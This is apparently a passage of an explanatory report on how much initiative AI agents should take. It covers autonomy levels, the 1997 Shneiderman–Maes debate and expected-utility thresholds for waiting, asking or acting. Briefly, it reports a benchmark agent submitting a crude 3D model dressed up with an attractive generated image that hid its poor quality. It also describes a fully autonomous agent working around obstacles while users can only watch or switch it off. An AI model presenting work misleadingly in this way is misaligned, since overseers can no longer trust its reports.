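At level 4, the user is an approver, who sees the plan but isn't asked to comment on it. The agent picks the datasets and interrupts only for things like a login or to confirm the format of the report. The wording of the agent's questions distinguishes level 3 from level 4. At level 3 the agent may ask what the user wants from the report, while at level 4 it has already chosen a bullet-pointed document and asks the user to confirm. At level 5 the agent asks nothing. If it meets an obstacle, it keeps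 trying or finds a way around it, and the user can only read the log or switch the agent off.

The same tests work for the currency bug. If Martin can edit the agent's files while it works, and it adjusts to his changes, he is a collaborator. If the agent asks which currencies the program must support, and he can only reply in messages, he is a consultant. If the agent presents a finished repair and asks permission to put it into use, he is an approver. Developers can build all three designs from the same model and tools.

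These roles describe what happens after the initial request. Feng and colleagues define the user as the person or agent who makes that request, so their levels assume there is one. A level 1 agent can still be proactive. For example, when the user opens a search engine, the agent may suggest queries unprompted, but it runs none of them without approval.

A good description of the coding agent should therefore include both that Martin starts it and that he is its approver. If the agent also checked the program every night and repaired whatever had broken, it would start that work itself, but Martin would still be its approver. Neither the IP continuum nor the five roles can express that change alone.

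Anyone classifying a design should say whose role the label describes. Lassiter and Bent compare Feng and colleagues' levels, which name the user's role, with an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, which names the AI's role. In Morris and colleagues' scale, "AI as a consultant" means that the system plays a substantial part, but only when a person calls on it. Feng and colleagues' "user as a consultant" means nearly the opposite, because the agent leads and the person advises.

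### Design on paper and behaviour in use

Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" that outsiders could use to check the level a developer assigns to an agent. Testers first run the agent on a set of tasks without help, and it counts as level 5 if it reaches the required score. If it falls short, a user joins in, first only approving or rejecting actions, then giving advice, and so on until the agent reaches the score. The agent's level depends on the least user involvement it needs to do so.

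This test doesn't fit well with Feng and colleagues' own view that autonomy is separate from capability, because it measures how much help an agent needs, and developers may have designed the agent to seek more help than that. Suppose an agent asks Martin several good questions but continues with its best guess if he doesn't answer. It might pass the unassisted round and count as level 5, although in ordinary use Martin would be a consultant.

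SAE International assigns levels by the manufacturer's design intention. It holds that no complete set of tests could establish a feature's level. A feature designed for Level 4 stays at Level 4 during road trials, even with a test driver ready to intervene. The design also determines the user's role. At Level 3, a driver who has improperly fallen asleep is still expected to take over.

That rule keeps the labels stable, but you can learn little from them about how people actually behave. Someone who accepts everything without reading it is still classified as an approver. Feng and colleagues list this kind of rubber-stamping among the open problems of level 4. A designer can answer the six questions from the specification, but should also watch a few people use the product to see whether they read the messages and know how to undo a mistake.

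### The objection to numbered levels

Numbering designs from manual to automatic may suggest that they should become more automatic. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, calls the ten levels "mind-limiting" for this reason. He thinks that adding the four stages does not help, because they still imply that full automation is the goal. He admits repeating the one-dimensional picture in a textbook. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had already judged levels of autonomy unproductive as a scientific basis for planning development in 2012.

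Shneiderman's examples show why the direction matters. The designers of an automatic control system on the Boeing 737 MAX believed it could not fail. They left it out of the user manual, and pilots were not trained to override it. After a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the US National Transportation Safety Board warned against introducing automation "because we can". Both cases are evidence against automating without regard for the people involved, but they don't show that a numbered scale misled the designers.

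Defenders of levels reply that a scale can describe designs without ranking them. SAE International states that its numbers do not rank designs by merit or technical sophistication, or give an order of deployment, and that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2 or 3. Feng and colleagues likewise say that more autonomy does not necessarily make an agent better. They recommend level 1 for high-stakes expert work, where an unsupervised error could have serious consequences, and for people learning a skill. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. Level 5 may be justified if the material is too complex for people to follow and they would introduce errors, or if the agent works in a closed environment and cannot affect the outside world.

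This reply is right about what the numbers mean, but some people will read them differently. SAE International's disclaimer is on page 36 of a 41-page document, and far more people have heard of "Level 5" than will read that page. Role names carry less of this risk because "observer" does not sound like a higher rank than "collaborator".

The reply does not address Shneiderman's other complaint, that automation and human control need separate axes. A surgical robot can be high on both, because its automation lets the surgeon make more precise cuts. Airbags are highly automated and leave no time for human control. Playing the piano needs no automation, because the pleasure is in doing it oneself. The classification partly covers human control through its questions about telling and undoing.

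### When one number is enough

A single number works well if the person using it needs to know only one thing. SAE International's levels classify cars by who drives, so they don't count systems that only warn the driver. A car that beeps at every lane marking and a car that stays silent can both be at Level 0. That omission would be a serious problem in a study of annoying interruptions, but not for a driver who needs to know whether to watch the road.

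Organisations can also use numbered levels to decide which systems to examine first. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which classifies agents that organisations build for themselves, measures autonomy with Feng and colleagues' five levels and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. This is reasonable for a first sorting, though the gap between two levels can exaggerate the difference in risk. Feng and colleagues imagine one agent that can earn money by itself and another that needs a person's approval to do so. If the person only has to click once, the two are about equally risky.

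A point on the IP continuum is enough to compare versions of one function that are otherwise alike. Martin's employer might test whether staff prefer an assistant that points out meeting requests, one that suggests calendar entries or one that adds them. If each version starts when an email arrives, reports what it has done and lets people reverse it, a number for each is enough to describe the difference being tested. If the last version also replies to the sender, which nobody can undo, the numbers no longer fully describe how the versions differ.

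## Why HCI and AI research differ over automated decisions

Shneiderman was objecting to software that decides for people long before he criticised the ten levels. He debated the issue with Pattie Maes, who ran the software agents group at the MIT Media Laboratory, at a conference on intelligent interfaces in January 1997 and again that March at CHI, the leading HCI conference. Excerpts appear in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997).

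### The case for direct manipulation

Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for a kind of interface that was already successful. Such interfaces respond within a tenth of a second and let users reverse each small step. One of his examples in the debate was FilmFinder, which shows 1,500 films as dots arranged by year and popularity. Users move sliders to narrow the selection, for example by excluding long films, and the titles appear once fewer than 25 remain.

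He argued that nobody could program an agent to look for everything a person might spot. A similar display showed 4,700 young offenders by age and by how many days officials took to decide on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, and far more cases had overrun than the officials expected. The display also had odd lines of dots, which the researchers took for a bug. When they clicked on the dots, they found young people from one county whom the police had brought in on the same day for possessing drugs. An agent told to find late decisions could easily have missed this pattern, because nobody knew to ask about it.

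Shneiderman also wanted interfaces to be predictable. When someone in the audience asked about cockpits and medical systems, he said that operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off, even when it could have helped. The same uncertainty can cancel out the effort an office assistant saves. If Martin can't tell which invitations his assistant will accept, he has to check his calendar after every one.

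Third, Shneiderman thought users wanted to feel that they had done the job themselves. ACM (1997), the computing society behind CHI, summarised his side's view in its announcement of the debate, saying that most people want "control and a sense of accomplishment".

He cared most about responsibility. He argued that people who can see and control what a system does are willing to take responsibility for the results, whereas calling computers "intelligent, autonomous agents" suggests that the computer is to blame when something goes wrong. He had collected press articles that described computers this way. In his view, either the programmers or the operators cause a computer failure, and designers should make that clear.

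### The case for agents

Maes defined a software agent as a program that has information about the user's habits and interests, uses it to take initiative, keeps running while the user does other things, and adapts as the user's interests change.

She thought people needed such software because computing had changed. Twenty years earlier, one person typically used one computer, and every file stayed where that person had put it. The web, by contrast, was vast, disorganised and always changing, so no display could lay it out like a collection of films. Most users had once been professionals, but many of the new ones could not program a video recorder. Users also had more and more to keep track of, and people with too much to do eventually have to delegate, as professors do to their students.

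Most of the agents she described leave the decision to the user. Letizia tracks what someone reads on the web, scans the pages linked from the current one and points out those that match their interests. The Remembrance Agent shows earlier emails from the sender of the message on the screen, which may include one the user forgot to answer. Firefly recommends films. On Isbell and Pierce's scale, these agents give notifications or suggestions.

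Kasbah, which buys and sells second-hand goods, is at the last point on the scale. Someone selling a CD might tell it to ask for $12, accept no less than $9, and lower the price only near the end of two months. It then negotiates by itself. Maes's group had tested it with 200 people. Kasbah has more autonomy than Letizia but takes less initiative, because it waits for the seller's instructions. The debate therefore covered two kinds of software under one name, and Shneiderman's point about responsibility applies much more to Kasbah.

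Some critics held that better interfaces would make agents unnecessary, but Maes replied that even a perfect interface for repairing her car would not make her want to repair it. She accepted that people who delegate a job don't learn to do it, but said she would rather learn other things. She did not mind letting a mechanic decide how to fix the car, as long as the result was satisfactory and it saved her time. But she held that users must be able to understand and bypass an agent, and should never feel out of control.

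Delegation is often harder than the mechanic example suggests. A driver can usually tell whether a repair worked, but Martin may never find out that his assistant declined a meeting he would have wanted to attend.

### How far they agreed

Shneiderman was delighted with Maes's remarks on understanding and control, and said he might have written her last slide himself. He also conceded "half a point" on software that adapts, using the example of a car. The driver turns the key and the car goes, while algorithms under the bonnet adjust the engine to the temperature and the fuel mixture. He did not object to this kind of adaptation if users could still predict the results of their actions.

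Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation and cannot replace it. She imagined a version of FilmFinder in which an agent highlights the parts of the display likely to interest the user. Someone in the audience asked whether the two approaches would eventually merge.

Shneiderman and Maes still disagreed about agents as a guiding idea. Shneiderman thought the idea limited designers' imagination and drew their attention away from the interface. He complained that the organisers of a conference on autonomous agents had refused to include supervising agents as a topic. Maes agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents, but did not see how this differed from responsibility for any other software.

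### Why HCI researchers were cautious

By 1997, HCI researchers had seen several attempts at intelligent interfaces fail. Shneiderman mentioned chatty bank machines and Microsoft Bob, a playful "social" interface for home computers. He also listed programs that answered database questions in ordinary English and had since disappeared from the market.

The most famous failure was Microsoft's Office Assistant, released with Office 97 at about the time of the first debate. It usually appeared as Clippit, an animated paper clip that most people called Clippy. If someone typed the opening of a letter, it offered to help write one. People who already knew how to write a letter had to dismiss it, and it would come back another time. Microsoft switched it off by default in Office XP and removed it from Office 2007.

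The Office Assistant gave designers a memorable example of how annoying unwanted initiative can be. But it is weak evidence against automated decisions, since it rarely made any. It also did not cause Shneiderman's doubts, because he had argued as early as 1989 that AI makes interfaces less predictable.

Experiments on menus provided better evidence. In 1989, Mitchell and Shneiderman studied a menu that put the most frequently used commands first. This should have reduced mouse movement, but the changing layout could slow people down and leave them less satisfied. *Design Space and Evaluation Challenges of Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (Findlater and Gajos, 2009) reviewed menus and toolbars that rearrange themselves to suit the user, and found mixed results.

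In 1994, Shneiderman and Sears tested a more successful design, "split menus", which move up to four frequently used commands to the top. The layout changed only once during the study, and people worked faster than with an ordinary menu. When Findlater and McGrenere later let the layout change after every selection, performance fell.

People were faster when commands were copied to the top rather than moved there, and they preferred the copies, since anyone who remembered a command's usual place could still find it there. But on toolbars, people overlooked or ignored useful copies between 7% and 19% of the time.

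Menus that predicted people's needs accurately made them efficient, but also less aware of the commands they weren't using. In a follow-up study, people who had used the more accurate menus did worse on new tasks. Maes was content not to learn about cars, but someone who relies on a program for work may later need its other features.

The benefits also varied from person to person. Gajos, Wobbrock and Weld tested a system that adjusts the interface to a user's physical abilities once, at the start. People with motor impairments became faster and more accurate with it, and strongly preferred it. Other people also became faster, but less so, and they preferred the look of the original interface.

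These experiments changed the position or appearance of commands, and users still chose which ones to run. A designer can't infer from them whether Martin would accept an assistant that answers his email. But they show that software can make work harder even when it correctly predicts what a user wants.

### AI research and finished tasks

AI research began with a different aim from HCI research. In *User Interface Goals, AI Opportunities*, Lieberman (2009) describes HCI's goal as making computers easier to use and more helpful, and AI's as modelling human thinking and building it into computers. Marti Hearst similarly writes in the introduction to *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues, that AI researchers build systems that perform intelligent actions, while HCI researchers build interfaces that help a person perform them.

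This difference in aims affects what each field sees as a failure. A system meant to reproduce intelligent action has not yet fully succeeded if it needs a person's help, but the designer of a system meant to help that person may want them involved.

The Remote Labor Index is a current example of a test that counts tasks completed without help. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from real freelance work. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the test has 240 projects in 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. For each project, an agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. One brief asks for a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, to fit a voiceover the client supplies. Human judges compare the result with a paid professional's version. An agent's "automation rate"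 is the share of projects in which its work is judged at least as good as the professional's.

Scores have risen quickly. The best agent achieved 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the latest result, 41.3% for that model at a high-effort setting. It also lists 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

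The index measures autonomy, or how much work an agent can do alone, but not initiative, because every project begins with a client's brief. It also doesn't show whether the client could have followed the work or changed its direction. An advertisement with one bad scene may count as a failure even if the client could have had it fixed in five minutes.

Checking the finished work can also be hard. In a bathroom redesign project, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted a crude 3D model along with an attractive picture made with an image generator. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice the model's poor quality. The Center for AI Safety also tried an automated judge, which scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human judges. A client who delegates a whole project has to do this checking or trust the agent.

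Even a very high score would not mean that AI could take over whole professions. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. Much professional work involves finding out what needs doing.

### What each field gets wrong about the other

Lieberman thought each field had an unjustified belief about the other. HCI researchers believed AI was unreliable, and AI researchers believed interfaces were merely cosmetic. He was not neutral, since he had built Letizia, but he criticised both sides.

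He disputed the first belief by arguing that HCI researchers judged AI's failures more harshly than their own. The first commercial window systems, such as the Xerox Star, also did badly, but nobody concluded that windows were a bad idea. He added that people stop thinking of a technology as AI once it works. By 2009, spam filters and programs that read scanned text were ordinary products, so AI got little credit for them and kept its reputation for failure.

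He also questioned how much predictability matters. Few people can say exactly where Microsoft Word will put a picture they insert, even though Word contains no agent. He thought it was better to ask whether complex software behaves reasonably. This is a fair point about a misplaced picture, which the user sees at once and can move. It is less convincing when an assistant sends messages, because Martin may find its reply to Ruth reasonable and still wish the assistant had not sent it.

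The second belief made AI systems worse than they needed to be. Researchers interested mainly in a learning algorithm often rushed the interface. Users then did badly in tests and rejected the whole idea. Lieberman cites several projects, including CALO, in which predictions confused people at first. The systems became much easier to use after the developers added feedback and explanations and set clearer expectations. Similarly, Shneiderman reported in 1997 that a leading AI researcher had admitted to him that decades of work on automated planning had come to little because users wanted to change the plan's parameters and the interface did not let them.

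Lieberman wanted HCI researchers to change their tests too. An assistant that learns from its user may be of little use in the first hour and very useful after a month, so a short comparison with ordinary software will favour the ordinary software.

### Attempts to combine the two approaches

Horvitz (1999) argued in *Uncertainty, Action, and Interaction* that automation and direct manipulation need not be alternatives, and proposed combining them so that people and computers can collaborate more naturally. LookOut's draft appointments are an example. Horvitz also worked out how such a program could calculate whether to act.

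Hearst describes mixed initiative as a flexible strategy in which the person and the computer each contribute what they do best at the most appropriate time. Her example is AIDE, a program that helps people explore data with statistical software. AIDE suggests next steps and follows the user's guidance.

This description doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate. For example, Martin may want to answer Ruth himself when his assistant has already judged that it should reply. The textbook chapter *Automation* describes a related difficulty, the "authority problem", in which common ways of dividing work between people and machines do not always leave the person with final control.

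Shneiderman insists on final human control in his later work. In *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2021) wants people to steer AI towards their own values, and rejects the idea that machines can replace human responsibility. He also claims that a design can have high levels of both automation and human control, which extends the concession he made about car engines in 1997. *Artificial Intelligence for Humankind*, a paper from a panel he took part in, lists "supertools", "active appliances" and control centres as alternatives to humanoid robots.

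One objection is that control is worth little to someone who doesn't know how to use it. During the CHI debate, Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. A colleague, Alan Wexelblat, was photographing the event with it, and almost every picture was unusable because the camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, usually a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman took part of the blame for not explaining this, and blamed Wexelblat and perhaps the manufacturer, whose design gave too little feedback, for the rest.

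*Automation* describes another difficulty, the "irony of automation". If designers automate everything they can, people are left with the tasks that were too hard to automate. Their role also becomes more critical, because an automated error may go unchecked until they step in. By then they may be out of practice. A system can therefore give its user full formal authority that is hard to exercise.

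There is also a limit in principle to combining automation with control. If Martin decides how to answer every invitation, his assistant has not automated those decisions. He can have a lot of both only by controlling something else, such as the rules, the spending limit, or whether he can undo an action. Kasbah's sellers did this when they set a lowest price and a deadline. Shneiderman's claim is right about this kind of control, but users still can't have both the relief of delegating a decision and the experience of making it.

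People can also vary their control over time. *Automation* compares sharing control with riding a horse. The rider keeps a loose rein on a familiar route and tightens it if the horse goes the wrong way.

### Three explanations of the split

Maes thought she and Shneiderman disagreed partly because they worked on different tasks. His users were mostly professionals with well-organised information, while hers were untrained people on a disorganised web. She had also chosen tasks in which mistakes did little harm. For example, a user loses only a few seconds if an agent recommends a dull web page.

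This only partly explains why both could point to successful designs, because both had also worked on the same task, choosing films. Shneiderman's FilmFinder offered sliders and a display of the whole collection, while Maes's Firefly offered recommendations. Maes said that people sometimes want to be "couch-potatoes" and wait for a suggestion. The same person might prefer FilmFinder one day and Firefly the next, so the better design depends on what the user wants at that moment as well as on the task.

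The argument also lasted because the two fields measured different things. Shneiderman wanted to know how long people took to learn a task, how fast they did it, how many errors they made and how much they remembered later. He treated satisfaction as secondary, though his laboratory had a 71-item questionnaire for it. AI researchers have more often measured how well the system performs on its own. In *Time to Put Humans Deeper into the AI Design Process*, McKendrick quotes Saleema Amershi of Microsoft Research as saying that the field optimises for accuracy and should also ask "what can people do with these models?"

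Results on one measure may not persuade people who care about the other. An agent could raise its score on the Remote Labor Index without becoming easier to supervise. Similarly, an interface could pass every usability test and still leave an overloaded user with all the work. Shared measures can resolve some disputes. For example, timing people as they used different menus gave researchers good reason to copy commands rather than move them, whatever they thought of agents in general.

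Some of the disagreement is about values, so measuring how quickly people finish tasks won't resolve it. Shneiderman thought a good interface should preserve people's role in doing the work and their responsibility for it. Maes wanted people to have control when they wished, but saw nothing wrong with giving it up to save time. Both thought users should understand their software and be responsible for it, so they differed in how much they valued control.

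The evidence from the debate fits a combination of the three explanations. Differences in tasks explain many of the opposing examples. Because the two sides used different measures, neither was convinced by the other's results. Even if they had studied the same tasks and used the same measures, they would still have differed in values. These differences don't divide the two fields neatly. Maes listed HCI among her areas of expertise, and Horvitz presented his combination of AI and direct manipulation at CHI, an HCI conference.

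### How far capable agents have narrowed it

An agent can now match a professional on two-fifths of a varied set of freelance projects, which makes it hard to doubt that intelligent interfaces are feasible. *IUI and agents for the new millennium (panel II)* describes earlier sceptics who had that doubt and also feared the interfaces' mistakes.

The fear of mistakes has better support. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. Agents can also do far more before anyone checks their work. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can work on engineering problems for days and direct more than a thousand other agents. Nobody could approve every step of that work, so Maes's argument about overload now applies to supervising agents as well as to doing the work.

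The two fields' measures have become more similar. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of their own active working time to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This measures how much a person gets done in a given time, as Shneiderman wanted, and also captures improvements in the AI. But one pilot on one technical task can't show how users in general fare, and the time saved doesn't show whether people felt in control.

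Agent designers have also adopted some of what HCI researchers asked for. In 1997, Shneiderman called for interfaces that showed people what their agents were doing so that people could supervise the agents. Several of the controls that Feng and colleagues consider essential, such as a shared view of progress, serve this purpose.

Researchers still disagree about whether people work best with AI as a "supertool" or as a collaborator. Maes and Shneiderman appeared together again in 2021 on a panel about this question, which Wang, Maes and colleagues describe in *Designing AI to Work with or for People*. Better models may not settle the disagreement. Even if Martin's assistant always chose the meetings he would have chosen, he might still prefer to run his own calendar, or he might be glad to leave it entirely to the assistant.

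## Calculating whether to wait, ask or act

Martin's assistant can estimate how likely he is to want Ruth's meeting in his calendar, then weigh the benefit of a correct guess against the harm of a wrong one. Horvitz set out a method for doing this in 1999, as part of his case for combining automation with direct manipulation, and used it in LookOut.

### How LookOut formed its estimate

Each time the user opened an email, LookOut made its estimate with a text classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort messages into groups. Horvitz trained the classifier on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to a calendar. If LookOut went ahead, a second stage searched the text for a day and time. It counted from the date of the email, so if Ruth had written "tomorrow" yesterday, LookOut took that to mean today.

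LookOut could ask its question through an animated character that spoke and listened. The user could answer "sure" or "go away". If the user didn't answer, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer for an answer when the user was more likely to want help.

Mutlu says in the university lecture *AI as Design Material* that LookOut never became a product, though Horvitz lists its brief appearance in a Microsoft television commercial in January 1999.

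### The threshold for acting

Let *p* be the probability that Martin wants the appointment. A *utility* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for him. The utilities below are invented for illustration.

| The assistant's choice | Martin wants the appointment | Martin doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0 |
| Wait | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Waiting scores 0.4 when he wants the appointment because he can still make the entry himself. Asking scores a little less than the best choice in each column, since he has to answer a question either way.

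The *expected utility* of a choice is the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability, with the results added together. For the first two choices:

- Act: 1.0 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p
- Wait: 0.4 × p + 1.0 × (1 − p) = 1 − 0.6p

Acting and waiting have equal expected value when p = 1 − 0.6p, which gives p = 0.625. If the assistant could not ask, it should act above that probability and wait below it.

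The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let B be the benefit of acting rather than waiting if Martin wants the appointment (here 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6), and H the harm of acting rather than waiting if he doesn't (here 1.0 − 0 = 1.0). Acting is better when the expected benefit, p × B, is greater than the expected harm, (1 − p) × H. Rearranging this gives:

p > H / (H + B)

"More likely than not" is therefore the right rule only if a wrong action does as much harm as a right one does good. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the assistant should be 90% sure before it acts.

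### Asking as a third choice

The expected utility of asking is 0.9p + 0.8(1 − p), or 0.8 + 0.1p. Asking and waiting have equal expected utility when 0.8 + 0.1p = 1 − 0.6p, so p = 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.286. Asking and acting have equal expected utility when 0.8 + 0.1p = p, so p = 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.889. The assistant should therefore wait when p is below 0.286, ask when it is between 0.286 and 0.889, and act when it is above 0.889.

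Asking is the best choice over a wide range of p because it avoids both bad outcomes. At p = 0.625, acting and waiting are each worth 0.625, while asking is worth about 0.86.

Now suppose that acting also sends Ruth an acceptance, which Martin would have to withdraw with an apology if he didn't want it sent. An unwanted action might then score −4 instead of 0. Horvitz used a scale from zero to one, but stretching or shifting all the utilities together doesn't change which choice is best. The expected utility of acting becomes p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4. Acting and asking now have equal expected utility when p = 4.8 / 4.9, or about 0.98. The lower threshold stays at 0.286 because it depends only on waiting and asking. Raising the harm of a wrong action therefore makes the assistant ask more often, but not wait more often.

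The utilities can change with circumstances, and Horvitz gives three examples. An unwanted action does more harm if the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. It does less harm on a large screen, where a new window covers less of the user's work, so the threshold falls. Failing to give wanted help is worse if the user is in a hurry, which also lowers the threshold.

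### Choosing a point on the IP continuum

The three choices match three points on Isbell and Pierce's scale. Waiting leaves the user to do the task alone, asking is a suggestion, and acting means the system decides. LookOut could also work at the two points between waiting and asking. In one mode it never acted by itself, but could alert the user by putting a red tick on its icon when it would otherwise have stepped in. If the user moved the pointer over the icon, a summary of the intended action appeared, much like a notification.

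A designer can add these responses to the calculation. Suppose a notification scores 0.7 if Martin wants the appointment, since it saves him some of the work, and 0.95 if he doesn't, since he can ignore it. Its expected utility is 0.95 − 0.25p. The assistant should now wait when p is below 0.14, notify him up to 0.43, make a suggestion up to 0.89, and act above that. Tang and colleagues state the general rule that if each response's expected utility plots as a straight line against p, the best response at any p is the one with the highest line, and the thresholds lie where the highest line changes.

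The table applies these numbers to five emails.

| Martin receives | p | Utility of an unwanted action | Best response | Point on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A newsletter that mentions a webinar | 0.05 | 0 | Wait | 1, user alone |
| A note from an old colleague: "we should catch up" | 0.30 | 0 | Mention that he is free on Friday | 3, notification |
| Ruth's proposal for Thursday at three | 0.80 | 0 | Draft an entry | 4, suggestions |
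| A weekly team meeting that he always attends | 0.97 | 0 | Add the entry | 5, system decides |
| A weekly call with a client, who will get an immediate reply | 0.97 | −4 | Draft the reply | 4, suggestions |

The right level of initiative depends on the assistant's confidence and the stakes, so one product may need several levels in a single morning. The last two emails have the same probability, but only the second needs Martin's approval, because a mistake there would reach a client.

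Mutlu finds the same pattern in current products. For example, Google Maps changes the route by itself if a road is closed, asks before switching to one that is five minutes faster, and otherwise just shows the traffic.

His example of the Apple Watch is less straightforward. If the watch detects a fall, it asks whether the wearer is all right, and calls the emergency services if there is no response within 60 seconds. Mutlu describes the threshold for calling as high, but Horvitz's formula suggests that it should be low, because a missed fall could be fatal while a false alarm is embarrassing. If missing a real fall is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and asking is not an option, the watch should call when the probability of a real fall reaches 1%. Asking first is sensible because it delays the call by only a minute, and a serious fall is more likely if the wearer doesn't respond.

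### What happens when the probability is wrong

The thresholds are useful only if p is *calibrated*, meaning that when the assistant gives emails a probability of 0.9, Martin wants the action for about nine in ten of them.

Suppose the assistant is overconfident and gives each email in a group a 0.99 probability that Martin wants the action, when he wants it for only 85% of them. An unwanted action scores −4, so the threshold for acting is 0.98, and the assistant acts every time. Its average score is 5 × 0.85 − 4 = 0.25. Asking would have averaged about 0.89 and doing nothing 0.49, so Martin would have been better off without the assistant, even though it guessed right 85% of the time.

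An error in p does no harm if it leaves p between the same two thresholds. If the assistant estimates 0.6 when the true figure is 0.8, it still asks, as it would have at 0.8. Overconfidence matters most near the threshold for a serious action, where it is also hard to detect. Telling reliably whether an assistant is right 98% or 99% of the time would take roughly a thousand similar cases, and Martin may not get that many invitations in years. For actions that could do serious harm, it is safer for the designer to require the assistant to ask than to rely on such a fine distinction.

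Calibration is harder with language models because many don't provide the probabilities behind their answers. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) tested one way around this for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. Once given an instruction, the robot can carry it out, ask about it or refuse. Derner assigned a loss of 20 to carrying out an unsafe instruction, 2 to asking about an unsafe one and 1 to asking about a clear one. If the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, the robot should carry it out only when the probability that it is clear exceeds 18/19, or about 95%.

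To estimate the probabilities, Derner had each model classify an instruction ten times as clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe. Depending on the model and its settings, all ten answers agreed for 74% to 98% of the instructions used to fit the method. But ten identical answers don't prove that the model is right, so the method has to allow for doubt. For example, it might treat ten "clear" answers as an 87.5% chance that the instruction is clear and about a 4% chance of each alternative. Those small chances are enough to make the robot ask, mainly because carrying out an unsafe instruction is so harmful. In two of the six configurations, the fitted allowance for doubt was so large that a robot relying on these votes alone would never have carried out a clear instruction.

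Derner therefore combined the votes with the model's own scores for ambiguity, impossibility and risk, and used 432 labelled household instructions to learn how much weight to give each. On 441 other household instructions, the combined method's average loss was 0.28, compared with 0.57 when the model was given the losses and chose for itself, and over 0.8 when it chose without them. The combined method carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions across the household set and two new settings, a factory cell and a delivery robot. But it carried out only 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% when the model simply chose.

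The method's advantage was smaller on instructions from sources other than those used to fit it. Derner compared it with three simpler approaches in the two new settings and on other researchers' navigation instructions for smart homes. It was significantly better in 19 of 36 comparisons and never significantly worse. The tests used written instructions and no moving robots, but the weaker results suggest that an assistant calibrated on one group's email may need checking before it handles another's.

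### Who sets the utilities

LookOut came with default utilities, which users could replace with their own. They could instead set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that anyone who sets a threshold has implicitly made a judgement about utilities.

That lets us check whether a threshold is reasonable. If Martin wants the assistant to act without asking only when it is at least 95% sure, he is treating an unwanted action as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary question, because 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. With the −4 in the example, the ratio was 48. Many people would find it easier to say whether one unwanted action is worse than 19 unnecessary questions than to score each outcome.

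No experiment can establish the correct ratio for everyone. Derner describes the losses in *CATWAY* as a statement of preference rather than an estimate. One of Martin's colleagues may find questions infuriating and not mind deleting the occasional wrong entry, while another wants to approve everything. Given the same email and the same p, the assistant should act for the first and ask the second. A default threshold based on the average user could suit neither.

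It also matters exactly what p measures. *PRISM* (2026) uses separate probabilities for whether the user needs help and whether they would accept it. An assistant should step in if the probability of acceptance is at least

F / (F + n × M)

where F is the cost of a false alarm, M is the cost of missed help and n is the probability of need. This is Horvitz's formula with the benefit of acting reduced when need is less likely. If missed help costs three times as much as a false alarm and the need is certain, the threshold is 0.25. If the probability of need is only 0.2, the threshold rises to about 0.63. Martin might accept a calendar entry that he could easily have made himself, so his acceptance alone is weak evidence that he needed the help.

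Even when an assistant is certain that the user needs help, it may not be justified in acting. Tang and colleagues point out that a poor proposal can make an intervention worthless. For example, the assistant may be sure that Martin wants to meet Ruth but unsure which Thursday she means. LookOut solved this problem by showing the calendar for the whole week.

### What a single decision leaves out

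Horvitz's calculation treats each email separately, so it can lead to too many interruptions. Suppose Martin receives 40 emails in a day, each with a 0.3 probability that he wants help, and the assistant can only wait, ask or act. Asking is worth 0.83 and waiting 0.82, so the assistant asks 40 times, and about 28 of those questions are needless. Each question gains only about 0.01, which would disappear if each interruption were even slightly more annoying than the last.

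Tang and colleagues address this by setting a limit on interruptions over time and adding a penalty to each one to keep the total within that limit. In the example, a penalty of 0.05 per question raises the lower threshold from 0.286 to 0.357, which eliminates all 40 questions.

But the penalty for asking also lowers the threshold for acting, from 0.889 to 0.833, because it makes asking less attractive relative to both acting and waiting. A designer who limits only the number of questions may therefore end up with an assistant that makes more decisions without consulting anyone. To prevent this, the designer can also penalize unrequested actions, or keep the threshold for acting at 0.889.

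The single calculation also treats waiting as final. In practice the assistant can wait now and help later, when Martin has finished reading or Ruth has written again. If being able to help later raises the value of waiting from 0.4 to 0.7 when he wants the appointment, the assistant shouldn't ask until p reaches 0.5. But if Ruth needs an answer within minutes, waiting may be worth only 0.1, and the assistant should ask once p reaches 0.2.

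The answers to questions may also improve future decisions. Tang and colleagues note that a question has no informational value if no possible answer would change what the assistant does or is allowed to do. An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, argue that the source of a probability should affect the choice between asking and acting. A home assistant might adjust the lights by itself if it has often seen what this user prefers in the same situation. If the same probability comes mainly from other people's habits, the assistant should only suggest the change.

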